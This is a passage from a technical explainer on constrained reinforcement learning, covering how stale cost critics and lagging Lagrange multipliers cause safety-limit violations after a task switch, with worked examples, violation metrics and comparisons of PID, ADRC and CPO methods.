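# Safety violations while a constrained reinforcement learning agent relearns after a change

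## Constrained learning and what goes stale when the task changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The policy is usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

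To discourage damage, a designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time something unsafe happens, but the right penalty size is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. The robot had a very large number of unsafe events when the penalty weight was 1, while a weight of 5 kept them low but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

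Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state directly how much harm is tolerable. The agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and must maximise the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, for its experiments. A robot has to reach a goal across a floor scattered with hazards. Touching a hazard adds to the cost, often without slowing the robot down, so the shortest path and the safe path differ. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit in the paper's simplest task was 25.

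The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities are the dynamics. The quantity that an ordinary agent maximises is the expected return of its policy π,

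J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function C and a limit d. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ].

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Experimenters often leave costs undiscounted, as Stooke and colleagues did. J_C(π) is then the average cost of an episode, and d is the highest average the designer allows.

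To improve a policy, the agent has to work out which actions led to the cost, as well as the total. It does this with a cost critic, a learned estimate of V_C(s), the expected future cost from state s under the current policy, or of Q_C(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The difference Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) is the action's cost advantage, which is positive if the action leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's usual behaviour in that state and negative if it leads to a lower one. Many agents have other learned parts. A Lagrangian method learns a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π). A shield uses a model of the environment to predict where an action leads and replaces the action if the predicted outcome looks unsafe.

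### What each kind of switch makes wrong

The correct output of a cost critic depends on the cost function, the dynamics and the policy the agent follows from then on. Reward does not appear in V_C. An abrupt change in the task (a switch) therefore damages different parts of the agent depending on what changed.

| What changes | Policy | Cost critic | Multiplier | Shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
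| Reward only | As safe as before, no longer the best | Right until the policy moves | Wrong weight | Right |
| Dynamics | May exceed the limit from the first episode | Wrong | Usually wrong | Wrong |
| Cost function | May exceed the limit from the first episode | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right about motion, wrong about what is unsafe |
| Limit only | Exceeds it at once if the new limit is below the current cost | Right | Wrong weight | Right, but with the wrong threshold |

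When only the reward changes, the old policy has the same constraint cost as before, so an agent that stopped learning at the switch would stay within its limit. The violations come from relearning. As the policy adapts to the new reward, it moves into states on which the critic has little data, and the multiplier is no longer the right size to restrain it. Stooke and colleagues describe a simple case in which every reward grows by the same factor. The best policy stays the same, but the correct multiplier grows by that factor. After a tenfold increase in reward, the old multiplier is a tenth of the size it needs to be, so the next updates trade safety for reward even though no hazard has moved.

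A change in dynamics has a more direct effect. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a car merging into traffic. The same action from the same place can now lead to a different situation because the surrounding vehicles drive faster or more aggressively. Until its policy adapts, the car keeps taking actions suited to the old traffic, and Tomashevskiy expects "bursts of unsafe behavior" during that time. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in simulated robots. All the methods whose training costs they compared violated the constraint more often just after a task change, although the constraint had stayed the same.

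A change in dynamics can also lower the cost, at least for a while. In two of the benchmarks from Coursey and colleagues, the cost counts the steps on which a robot runs faster than a speed limit. A robot that has just lost a leg and can barely run will not exceed that limit. The violations may come later, once the agent has relearned how to run fast, and measuring only the first few episodes would miss them.

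A change in the cost function or the limit does not alter the physical dynamics. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a moving threshold with a speed limit that drops while a car is driving. If the critic predicts speed, its predictions remain as accurate as before, and the agent can compare them with the new limit as soon as it learns it. A new cost function invalidates more of what the agent has learned. If a strip of floor becomes off-limits, a robot's model of its own motion still holds, but the costs it has recorded for that strip are now wrong, and the critic learned from them. A shield with a fixed definition of danger has the same weakness. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, warns that fixed safety specifications and reactive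 shields "can become obsolete or intervene too late" when the dynamics, the costs or the operating context change.

Task changes in experiments often combine these types. For example, when a robot arm switches from turning off a faucet to pushing a button, with a mug in the way that it must not tip, the reward and the objects on the table change and only the cost stays fixed.

### A stale critic in numbers

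How long does a wrong prediction last? An invented example gives a feeling for it. Before the switch a critic predicts, correctly, that an episode will cost 2. The switch raises the true cost to 20. The limit is 10, and each update of the critic closes 10% of the remaining gap between its prediction and the truth. After n updates the prediction is

20 − 18 × 0.9ⁿ,

which gives 3.8 after the first update, then 5.4, 6.9, 8.2 and 9.4, and only after the sixth update 10.4. If the agent runs one episode per update and leaves its policy alone for as long as the critic's output stays under the limit, it goes through six episodes at 10 above the limit before anything in the critic indicates a problem. That is 60 units of excess cost. The prediction needs 28 updates to come within 1 of the truth.

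A smaller rise in cost takes longer to detect. Had the true cost risen to 12 rather than 20, the same critic's estimate would have needed sixteen updates to cross the limit, because it approaches 12 slowly and 10 is most of the way there. The harm per episode would be 2 instead of 10, for a total of 32. Overestimates don't add cost, but they reduce reward, because a critic that still predicts 20 after the true cost has fallen to 2 makes the agent overcautious.

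The example simplifies the critic's learning to a single rate of 10%. A real critic is a neural network with separate errors in every state. It usually learns from targets that contain its own predictions for the next state, so a correction has to spread back to earlier states from those where the cost occurs.

The six-update delay applies in full only to agents that use the critic's output to decide whether they are safe, such as those that use it to accept or reject each action. Many popular methods are on-policy, meaning they learn from episodes run with the current policy, and they measure the episode cost directly from those episodes. In constrained policy optimization, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, each update begins with a fresh batch of episodes. From this batch the algorithm separately estimates the measured excess c = J_C(π) − d and the gradient b, the direction in which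 the policy's parameters would have to move to change the cost. The gradient depends on cost advantages, which in practice come from a critic. Stooke and colleagues also separate the two, using the sampled episode cost to set the multiplier and a cost critic for the policy gradient.

In such a method, the first full batch after the switch already shows a cost of 20, but the policy update may still go in the wrong direction. Consider a second invented example, in which the policy chooses equally often in some state between action A, which used to lead to a future cost of 1, and action B, which used to lead to 3. The critic's value for the state is the average, 2, so A has an advantage of −1 and B of +1. After the switch, A leads to a cost of 20 and B to 5. The measured cost is now 12.5, above the limit of 10, so the algorithm pushes hard to reduce it. But if it takes its advantages from the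 stale critic, it shifts probability towards A. Going from 50% to 60% on A raises the true cost from 12.5 to 14. Real algorithms reduce this error because their advantage estimates also include costs from the new episodes. The size of the reduction depends on how far ahead each estimate uses measured costs before relying on the critic.

The opposite failure also occurs. If a batch straddles the switch, with eight episodes at a cost of 2 before it and two at a cost of 20 after it, the average cost is 5.6. The agent then appears to be well within its limit, however good the critic is. Smoothing the measured cost over many past episodes, a common way to handle noise, makes this error last longer.

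### Counting the violations

Whether an agent has behaved safely through a switch depends a good deal on how one counts. The central measure here is the cumulative violation,

Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − d),

where Cₖ is the cost of episode k. Each term is the excess cost of one episode, and an episode below the limit counts as zero. Stooke and colleagues use nearly the same sum as a figure of merit for a whole training run, except that they add up the average cost of each successive policy instead of the cost of each episode. Three other numbers help to describe the shape of a transient. The peak is the largest excess in any one episode. The time to recovery is the number of episodes before the cost is back under the limit and stays there, which requires a decision about what "stays" means; the calibration that Tomashevskiy uses in the adjustment-speed paper counts a recovery when the average rate of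 violations over a fixed horizon after the change falls below a tolerated level. The final cost is the average over the last episodes of training, and it tells whether the agent has achieved asymptotic satisfaction, that is, whether it meets the limit once learning has settled.

Suppose a run has a cost limit of 25, and after a switch the first five episodes have a cost of 65 each and the next twenty have a cost of 15 each. The cumulative violation is 5 × 40 = 200, the peak violation is 40, recovery takes five episodes, and the final cost is 15, which is below the limit. If we instead sum the signed differences from the limit, the first five episodes contribute +200 and the next twenty contribute −200. The sum is zero and the average cost over the twenty-five episodes is exactly 25, so the signed measure shows no violation.

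This matters because much of the theory of constrained learning was built on signed sums. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) call the problem "cancellation of errors", a term they take from earlier work by Efroni and others. They point out that an agent can swing back and forth around a safe policy, violate the constraint heavily on every other swing, and still have a small signed sum. This cannot happen when the sum includes only positive parts, and a bound on that sum also limits the number of bad episodes. For example, if the cumulative violation is 200, at most five episodes can have an excess of 40 or more.

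Criticism of signed sums, which let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, is now standard. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that when only positive violations are summed, an agent cannot make up for large violations in early episodes by playing very safe policies later. This reasoning closely fits a task change. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, write that cancellation obscures prolonged unsafe behaviour. They mention power grids, where violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. A signed sum is reasonable for some costs. If the cost is wear on a robot's joints, and wear simply adds up, a hard week followed by an easy one may be equivalent to two average weeks.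 Anyone using a signed sum needs to state that the particular harm behaves this way.

Raw totals also fail to show whether an agent broke the limit. Coursey and colleagues report a "Total Cost", which is all the cost incurred during training on a task divided by the number of times the agent visited the task, without subtracting the limit. The raw total in the example above is 625, the same as for an agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in each of twenty-five episodes and never breaks the limit. A lower total in their results is good evidence of less unsafe behaviour overall, but calculating the cumulative violation requires the cost of each episode.

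The cumulative violation doesn't distinguish a long, small violation from a short, large one. A hundred episodes at a cost of 27 give the same sum, 200, as five episodes at 65, but the cost peaks at only 2 above the limit and never recovers. Which is worse depends on what the cost stands for, so a report should give the peak and the recovery time alongside the sum.

Noise in episode costs can also add to the measured violation, even when a policy meets the limit on average. Suppose a policy's episodes cost 15 or 35 with equal probability and the limit is 25. Theoretical papers compute violation from the policy's expected cost, which gives zero here. If violation is counted episode by episode, the average excess is 5, and the total after a thousand episodes is about 5,000 without any switch. To attribute violations to a switch, one has to compare them with the rate before the switch or with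 an agent that never went through one.

### A limit on the average, or a rule for every step

Everything so far has treated safety as an average. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d allows violations by design. A policy with nine harmless episodes and a tenth that costs 250 satisfies a limit of 25. Researchers call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint is a rule that must hold at every single step. Wachi and colleagues write it as

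P[ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step t,

with a threshold ξ on the cost of one step, and they allow the threshold to differ from step to step, as with the changing speed limit. Between the two lies a rule that the total cost of an episode must stay under the limit with probability 1. No single episode may then exceed the limit, but the agent is free to spread the permitted cost over the steps as it likes.

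Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations usually achieve more safety and less reward, and that the choice depends on the application. The every-step rule suits irreversible harms. The average suits harms measured as rates, such as wear, minor collisions or delays. It is also practical because it has the same form as the reward, so most standard reinforcement learning methods still apply.

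Algorithms also differ in when the constraint has to hold. Some try to reach the required level of safety after convergence and only encourage it during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, these usually limit cumulative cost. Others try to guarantee safety during training as well, and typically rely on rules that apply at each step. This distinction matters much more for an agent that keeps meeting new tasks than for one in a fixed environment, because each switch puts the agent back into training. If switches arrive faster than the agent recovers, it never reaches the converged state in which the first kind of algorithm is meant to be safe.

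If the limit applies to the average, the agent can discover an unannounced switch by taking some unsafe steps and still stay within the limit, provided that it learns quickly and has some room to spare. If the rule applies to every step, the first violation is already a failure. When an action that was safe before the switch becomes dangerous, and nothing the agent can observe reveals this beforehand, faster learning can't prevent that violation. The agent needs some knowledge that remains true across the switch, such as a bound on how much the dynamics can change, or a fallback action that is safe both before and after.

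Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, study costs that change from one episode to the next and give results for what they call "hard constraint violation". The term can mislead, because it refers to the sum of the positive amounts by which each policy's expected cost exceeds its limit. A value of zero would mean that every policy met its limit on average, but individual steps and episodes could still be as costly as before.

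### Constrained learning when the task itself changes

A CMDP describes one fixed task. Coursey and colleagues extend it to a sequence of tasks, which they number with an index τ. The states and actions stay the same, and everything else can depend on the task:

(S, A, {p_τ}, {r_τ}, {C_τ}, {d_τ}),

with dynamics p_τ, reward r_τ, cost C_τ and limit d_τ. They call this a non-stationary constrained Markov decision process, and define safe continual reinforcement learning as the problem of finding, during each task τ, a policy that earns as much reward as possible on τ under two conditions:

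- on every earlier task, the policy earns at most a small amount ε less than the policy that the agent had learned there;
- on every earlier task and on the current one, its expected cost stays within that task's limit.

The definition requires a single policy to keep performing well and safely on tasks that the agent is not currently practising, in case they return. It also covers every type of switch in the table above, including a sudden change of the cost function or the limit. The accompanying benchmarks don't test that kind of change. In them, the agent loses and regains legs, or the arm gets a new task, while the rule about speed or the mug stays constant.

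The definition also specifies what the final policy for a task should be like, but not what may happen while the agent is learning it. Stooke and colleagues cover this for a single task by maximising the reward of the current policy while, ideally, every policy up to and including that one has kept within the limit. Extended over a sequence of tasks, this would forbid transient violations, at least on average. Cumulative violation measures how far a learner falls short of that ideal, and later theorems on such sums show how much of it a learner can avoid.

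In their abstract, Coursey and colleagues call transient violations during adaptation "unacceptable" for controllers that act in the physical world, but they study a milder problem. They treat safety as a soft constraint, enforced on average, so that they can examine how it trades off against adaptation. They also assume that the agent is told when the task changes, so that their comparison does not depend on how well a separate detector works. Both choices are sensible for a first benchmark, but the second makes the agent's position much easier. An agent that knows when the task changes can start to rely less on its critic, slow down or discard old data before the first bad episode. Without that signal, it may have to infer the change from costs it has already incurred. Coursey and colleagues list hard constraints and imperfect detection of task changes among their open questions.

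## Lagrangian methods: a penalty that lags behind the cost

The most common way to train a constrained agent is to turn the cost limit into a penalty on reward. The agent loses λ units of reward for every unit of cost, and the training procedure adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, according to the costs it measures. After a change, the old λ is usually wrong. If it is too low, the standard rule raises it only after episodes exceed the limit.

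### The multiplier and its update

The Lagrangian objective combines reward and constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The agent looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, and the training procedure looks for the λ ≥ 0 that makes it as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ makes L smaller, so λ goes up. If the cost is below the limit, λ goes down towards zero. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size α gives the update

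λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

The policy update is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined advantage A_R − λA_C, where A_R is the reward advantage of an action and A_C its cost advantage. PPO-Lagrangian, which Coursey and colleagues ran on robots that lose legs, uses this combined advantage in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large policy changes at each update. The multiplier update can also run after training, with the network's weights frozen, as in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

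The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The correct value, λ*, depends on the task. It is the rate at which the best reward achievable within the limit increases as the limit is raised slightly. If λ is below λ*, the agent gains by breaking the limit, and if λ is above λ*, it gives up reward to stay further inside the limit than it has to.

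### Why cost and multiplier swing a quarter cycle apart

If λ does not hit zero on the way, K updates give

λ_K = λ₀ + α Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d).

The multiplier λ is a running total of past excesses over the cost limit. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues trace the method's violations to it. λ grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is then strongest when no correction is needed, and the cost keeps falling. λ shrinks while the cost is below the limit, so it is lowest when the cost rises back to the limit and the next violation begins.

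A simplified model shows where the quarter cycle comes from. Write x for the excess J_C − d, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ is above λ*:

dx/dt = −k(λ − λ*), dλ/dt = αx.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = −kαx, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The excess follows a cosine and the multiplier follows a sine, 90 degrees behind. Real training has some damping. Stooke and colleagues start from equations that Platt and Barr published in 1988, in which a damping term depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If the damping is positive, the oscillations die out, but a neural network's objective may not have the curvature needed to make it positive.

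The running total also explains why a signed sum of violations can look good for these methods. Over a full swing λ returns to where it started, so the signed excesses add up to zero, however high the peaks were. To adapt by raising the multiplier by Δλ, the agent has to accumulate at least Δλ/α units of excess cost.

According to Stooke and colleagues, convergence proofs have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly adjusted to one multiplier value before the next. But a smaller α increases Δλ/α, so going from α = 0.01 to α = 0.001 raises the minimum excess for a given correction tenfold. The proofs guarantee that the constraint is satisfied asymptotically, and many policies may exceed the limit before then. An agent in a fixed task goes through this period once, but if the task keeps changing, it may do so after every switch.

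### A four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200

Stooke and colleagues demonstrated the problem on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot with twelve joints must press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the standard update and a cost limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter cycle apart. The oscillation occurred without a switch because the pressure on cost changes as the robot gets better at earning reward.

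Their remedy was a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. With Δ = J_C − d, the rule is

I ← max(0, I + Δ),
λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)),

where J_C,prev is an earlier measurement of the cost. The gain K_I plays the part of α. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears when the excess does. In the spring model it adds friction: with λ = K_P x plus the integral, the equation becomes d²x/dt² + kK_P dx/dt + kK_I x = 0. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even below the limit, and does nothing when the cost falls.

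In DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. Raising K_I alone to 0.1 also eliminated the cost swings, but the robot earned less reward over the 40 million steps of training. Noise in the cost measurements made the penalty jump between its extremes, which hindered steady learning. Proportional control with K_I = 0.001 damped most of the swings and kept the reward high. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

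Stooke and colleagues plotted total violations over whole training runs for four tasks, averaging four runs per point. Proportional control lowered the total in all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term was fast enough to dominate, and the proportional term made little difference.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, the average training cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) also tried PID first and still had oscillations.

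### The update after a switch, in numbers

In a hypothetical example, the cost limit is 25 and the step size is α = 0.01. The old task needed no penalty, so λ = 0. Switching to the new task raises the episode cost to 65, and in the new task λ* = 2.

If the cost stays at 65 until the multiplier λ reaches 2, each update adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so integral control needs five updates, over which the excess totals 5 × 40 = 200. With a proportional gain of 0.05, the first batch of episodes after the switch gives λ = 0.05 × 40 + 0.4 = 2.4, so the penalty is strong enough after 40 units of excess instead of 200.

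That comparison flatters the proportional term, which fades as the cost comes down. For a fairer one, let the cost respond gradually: each update lowers it by 5 for every unit by which λ exceeds 2, and raises it by 5 for every unit by which λ falls short. Running the two rules from the same starting point gives these results:

| | Integral only | With K_P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies above the limit before the first return to it | 11 | 11 |
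| Largest excess | 57 | 40 |
| Summed excess | 455 | 232 |
| What follows | Cost falls far below the limit, then a second violation | Cost dips about 4 below the limit, then settles |

The proportional term roughly halves the damage and prevents the second violation. It does not speed up the return to the limit, and no choice of K_P could bring the sum below 200. Once the cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero, so the integral term has to supply the whole multiplier of 2. With K_I at 0.01, that requires a sum of 200, which grows only while the cost is above the limit. A larger K_I lowers this minimum but brings back the noise problem from DoggoButton1. If the designer knows that a switch is coming, it is simpler to raise the integral manually in advance.

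The sums above count each policy once. In the DoggoButton1 experiments, each update used 13,312 steps, or about thirteen episodes, so an excess of 200 summed over policies would be roughly 2,700 summed over episodes.

Practical implementations also smooth the proportional term, which suits a noisy but fixed task but removes most of the early response to a switch. Stooke and colleagues used a moving average with a coefficient of 0.95, so each update moves the average only 5% of the way to the new measurement. In the first version of the example, with the cost fixed at 65, this reduces the proportional contribution after one update from 2 to 0.1. The multiplier is then 0.50, 1.00, 1.49 and 1.97 after the first four updates. It passes 2 only at the fifth, when the plain integral rule also reaches 2.

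### A multiplier left too high

A switch can also make the task easier. The old penalty λ is then too high, and the agent avoids costs that the limit allows. At first this only loses reward and adds no violations, but it can last a long time because λ can rise faster than it can fall. The cost can exceed the limit d by any amount but can be at most d below it. With d = 25 and α = 0.01, λ can fall by at most 0.25 per update, and with d = 0 it can't fall at all.

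Suppose that after a hard switch the robot needs 50 updates to learn any safe behaviour, with an average excess of 40. The multiplier λ climbs to 20. If the correct value is 2, it takes at least 72 updates to come back down, even if the agent incurs no cost in that time. Control engineers call this windup. With the scaling that Stooke and colleagues use, which divides the objective by 1 + λ, reward has a weight of less than 5% when λ is 20. Zhang, Lin and colleagues noticed that the integral, which is the running total of past excesses, grows quickly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. They replaced it with a weighted average of past excesses, which doesn't accumulate in the same way. But the average goes to zero once the cost has settled at the limit, so it can't maintain a penalty that the task needs permanently. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term for this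 reason.

An easier task can also cause violations, because λ may fall too far. Stooke and colleagues tested this in the supplement to their paper by raising the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1, a task with a simple point-shaped robot, and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. The cost rose past the new limit. Derivative control slowed the rise and reduced the overshoot.

The same arithmetic applies when the limit rises, with the sign reversed. Suppose an agent has settled at a cost of 10 with λ = 2, and the limit goes up to 35. The multiplier then falls by 0.25 per update while the cost stays at 10. If the new task needs λ = 1, the multiplier reaches that value after four updates. But the cost is still far below 35, so λ keeps falling, and by the time the cost reaches the new limit, λ is too low to stop it there. The derivative term helps because the cost is already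 rising at that point. The experiment is a mild test because the controller receives the new limit immediately and neither the dynamics nor the cost function changes.

### What a faster multiplier cannot repair

All these controllers rely on a higher λ leading to a lower cost, but a stale cost critic can reverse that relation. In the invented state from earlier, action A used to have a lower cost than action B. After the switch A costs 20 and B costs 5, but the stale critic still gives A a cost advantage of −1 and B one of +1. If B also has a reward advantage of +1 against −1 for A, then at λ = 0 the agent would shift towards B, which is now the safe choice. At λ = 2 the combined advantage is −1 − 2 × (−1) = +1 for A and 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 for B, so the agent shifts towards A. The measured cost then rises, and the controller raises λ, which strengthens the push towards A.

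In that situation, a fast controller does more harm than a slow one until the critic catches up. Agents that also use the critic to estimate the excess are in the most danger, since they may not raise λ at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that an inaccurate cost critic can make an agent misjudge whether it is within the limit. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, describe how bad cost estimates early in training make λ fluctuate or drift, so that the agent keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost. Their description concerns a critic that has not yet learned the task, but a critic that has learned the wrong task has the same effect.

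Some agents make the problem worse by training a single critic on R − λC. Every change in λ then makes the critic out of date, even if the environment hasn't changed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) points out that after a large change in λ, the agent must relearn the whole value function, which is slow. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate critics for reward and cost and combining them only when they update the policy.

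Girstl and colleagues describe an agent that also separates costs from dynamics. It learns M(s, a), the predicted discounted sum of features after action a in state s, and a weight vector w that converts features into cost. The predicted future cost is w · M(s, a). If a hazard moves, the agent can correct w directly from the costs it observes at single steps, without waiting for corrections to spread back through a critic. They tested the agent on a two-dimensional navigation task with a cost limit of 5, where each step inside a hazard cell costs 1 and the hazard cells change during training. They report that it adapts within a few interactions with the environment. The method suits changes in the cost function, but a change in dynamics would make M outdated. The method would also fail on a new kind of hazard that the learned features do not distinguish.

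### Multiplier rules since 2026

Stooke and colleagues tested real switches with limit changes, Girstl and colleagues with moving hazards, and Coursey and colleagues with lost legs. The DoggoButton1 runs and the later comparisons with PID control used fixed tasks, and the newer multiplier rules were also tested on fixed benchmark tasks. Results on fixed tasks show how well a rule damps the oscillations caused by the agent's own learning, but its behaviour after a switch has to be inferred from how the rule works.

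Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. They model the cost's acceleration as f − λ, where λ is the multiplier and the disturbance f combines all the unknowns: noise, changes in the policy and modelling error. A small additional calculation, the observer, estimates f from the measured costs, and the multiplier compensates for it. To prevent abrupt changes in the penalty, the controller follows a smooth path from the initial cost down to the limit d. PID control is a special case of the resulting formula.

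The table gives their results for PPO with a limit of 25, averaged over whole training runs and five random seeds. The first number in each cell is the percentage of episodes above the limit and the second is the mean excess.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% / 59.8 | 85.1% / 45.3 | 50.2% / 14.8 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% / 15.9 | 52.8% / 12.3 | 21.4% / 7.7 |
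| RacecarGoal | 80.9% / 31.2 | 72.3% / 27.1 | 47.1% / 12.3 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% / 15.5 | 70.8% / 28.2 | 47.3% / 12.5 |

Zhang and colleagues define the mean excess as an average over violating episodes only, but the numbers fit an average over all episodes better. In RacecarGoal, the plain multiplier's average cost was 54.2, which is 29.2 above the limit. If the mean excess of 31.2 applied only to the 80.9% of episodes that violated the limit, it would account for only about 25 of that 29.2. If it is instead an average over all episodes, multiplying it by the number of episodes gives the cumulative violation.

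ADRC did best in every row, but results varied widely between seeds. For example, the 47.1% in RacecarGoal has a standard deviation of 21.6 points. PID did worse than the plain multiplier on both measures in RacecarPush. The plain multiplier had a step size of 0.035 and the PID controller an integral gain of 0.01, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added terms. Even with ADRC, the average cost over training was above 25 in three of the four tasks.

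The theory behind these results does not cover abrupt switches. The stability analysis assumes that f changes at a bounded rate, on the grounds that each policy update is small and similar policies have similar costs. After a switch, the cost can jump even if the policy has not changed. If the designer restarts the smooth path after a switch that raises the cost from 25 to 65, the controller's target descends gradually and is itself above the limit. With a speed setting of 0.1, one of the values in the paper, and one unit of time per update, the excess along the target path adds up to 800. Without a restart, the path stays at the limit, and the controller responds at once but loses the protection against abrupt changes.

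Augmented Lagrangian methods add a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(J_C − d)², to the ordinary penalty when the cost is above the limit. The effective multiplier is then the combined slope of the two penalties, λ + ρ(J_C − d), so ρ acts much like a proportional gain. In the example with a cost of 65, ρ = 0.05 would immediately add 2 to the effective multiplier.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to stabilise a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. Such a network could raise the penalty around a new hazard and leave it unchanged elsewhere. In practice, they explain, the network spreads penalties from hazards to nearby safe states, and can lose a valid penalty for a dangerous state when the policy stops visiting it. They train the network by regression towards the value that the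 exact update would give, max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted cost from that state. On eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, their agent trained more steadily and combined reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with. The paper shows violations during training as learning curves and gives no totals.

The "instantaneous" feedback in this method comes from F, the output of a cost critic that learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The buffer holds 2 million steps, and the training run lasts 4 million. If the task switched halfway through, the buffer would be full of data from the old task, and replacing it all would take another 2 million steps. Meanwhile, the quadratic penalty would respond to the old costs. Stooke and colleagues' proportional term doesn't have this weakness because it uses the measured episode cost.

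A third proposal drops the running total altogether. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a penalty triggered only by violations can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late. They calculate λ afresh from each batch of episodes, using the average cost c and a second average m that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the cost penalty. Between its lower and upper bounds, the multiplier satisfies

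λ = β(c + m − d),

with a fixed constant β. It can therefore be positive while the cost is still below the limit. For example, with d = 25, an average cost of 15 and a weighted average of 18, the bracket is 8.

This rule keeps no running total that has to build up after a switch and unwind afterwards, but its final cost can stay above the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues prove that their method reaches the exact optimum if β matches the correct multiplier, but a switch changes that multiplier. Suppose the two averages are equal. With β = 0.08, the rule gives λ = 2 at a cost of 25, so a task that needs a multiplier of 2 settles at its limit of 25. If a switch raises the required multiplier to 4, the bracket has to be 50, and the agent settles at a cost of 37.5. The agent responds to the change in the first batch, but its cost then stays 12.5 above the limit until someone adjusts β.

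## Constrained policy optimization: a robot arm that must not spill a mug

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) also penalizes cost, but the penalty weight does not have to build up after a switch. Achiam and colleagues designed the algorithm to recalculate the weight at every update from the latest batch of episodes, setting it just high enough to keep the next policy within the cost limit. This can fail after a switch because the policy can move only a short distance in each update and the calculation relies on cost estimates that may be stale.

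### One update, step by step

The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy π_k. It then needs to predict the cost of a slightly different policy π without running it. CPO uses an approximation, the surrogate cost:

J_C(π) ≈ J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The states s come from episodes of the old policy π_k, the actions a come from the new policy, and A_C is the cost advantage under π_k. The surrogate reward has the same form. Neither surrogate accounts for the new policy visiting new states, so both are accurate only when the new policy is close to π_k.

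For this reason, CPO searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policy, averaged over the visited states, is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. In a state with two equally likely actions, δ = 0.01 allows the probability of one action to rise from 50% to about 57%.

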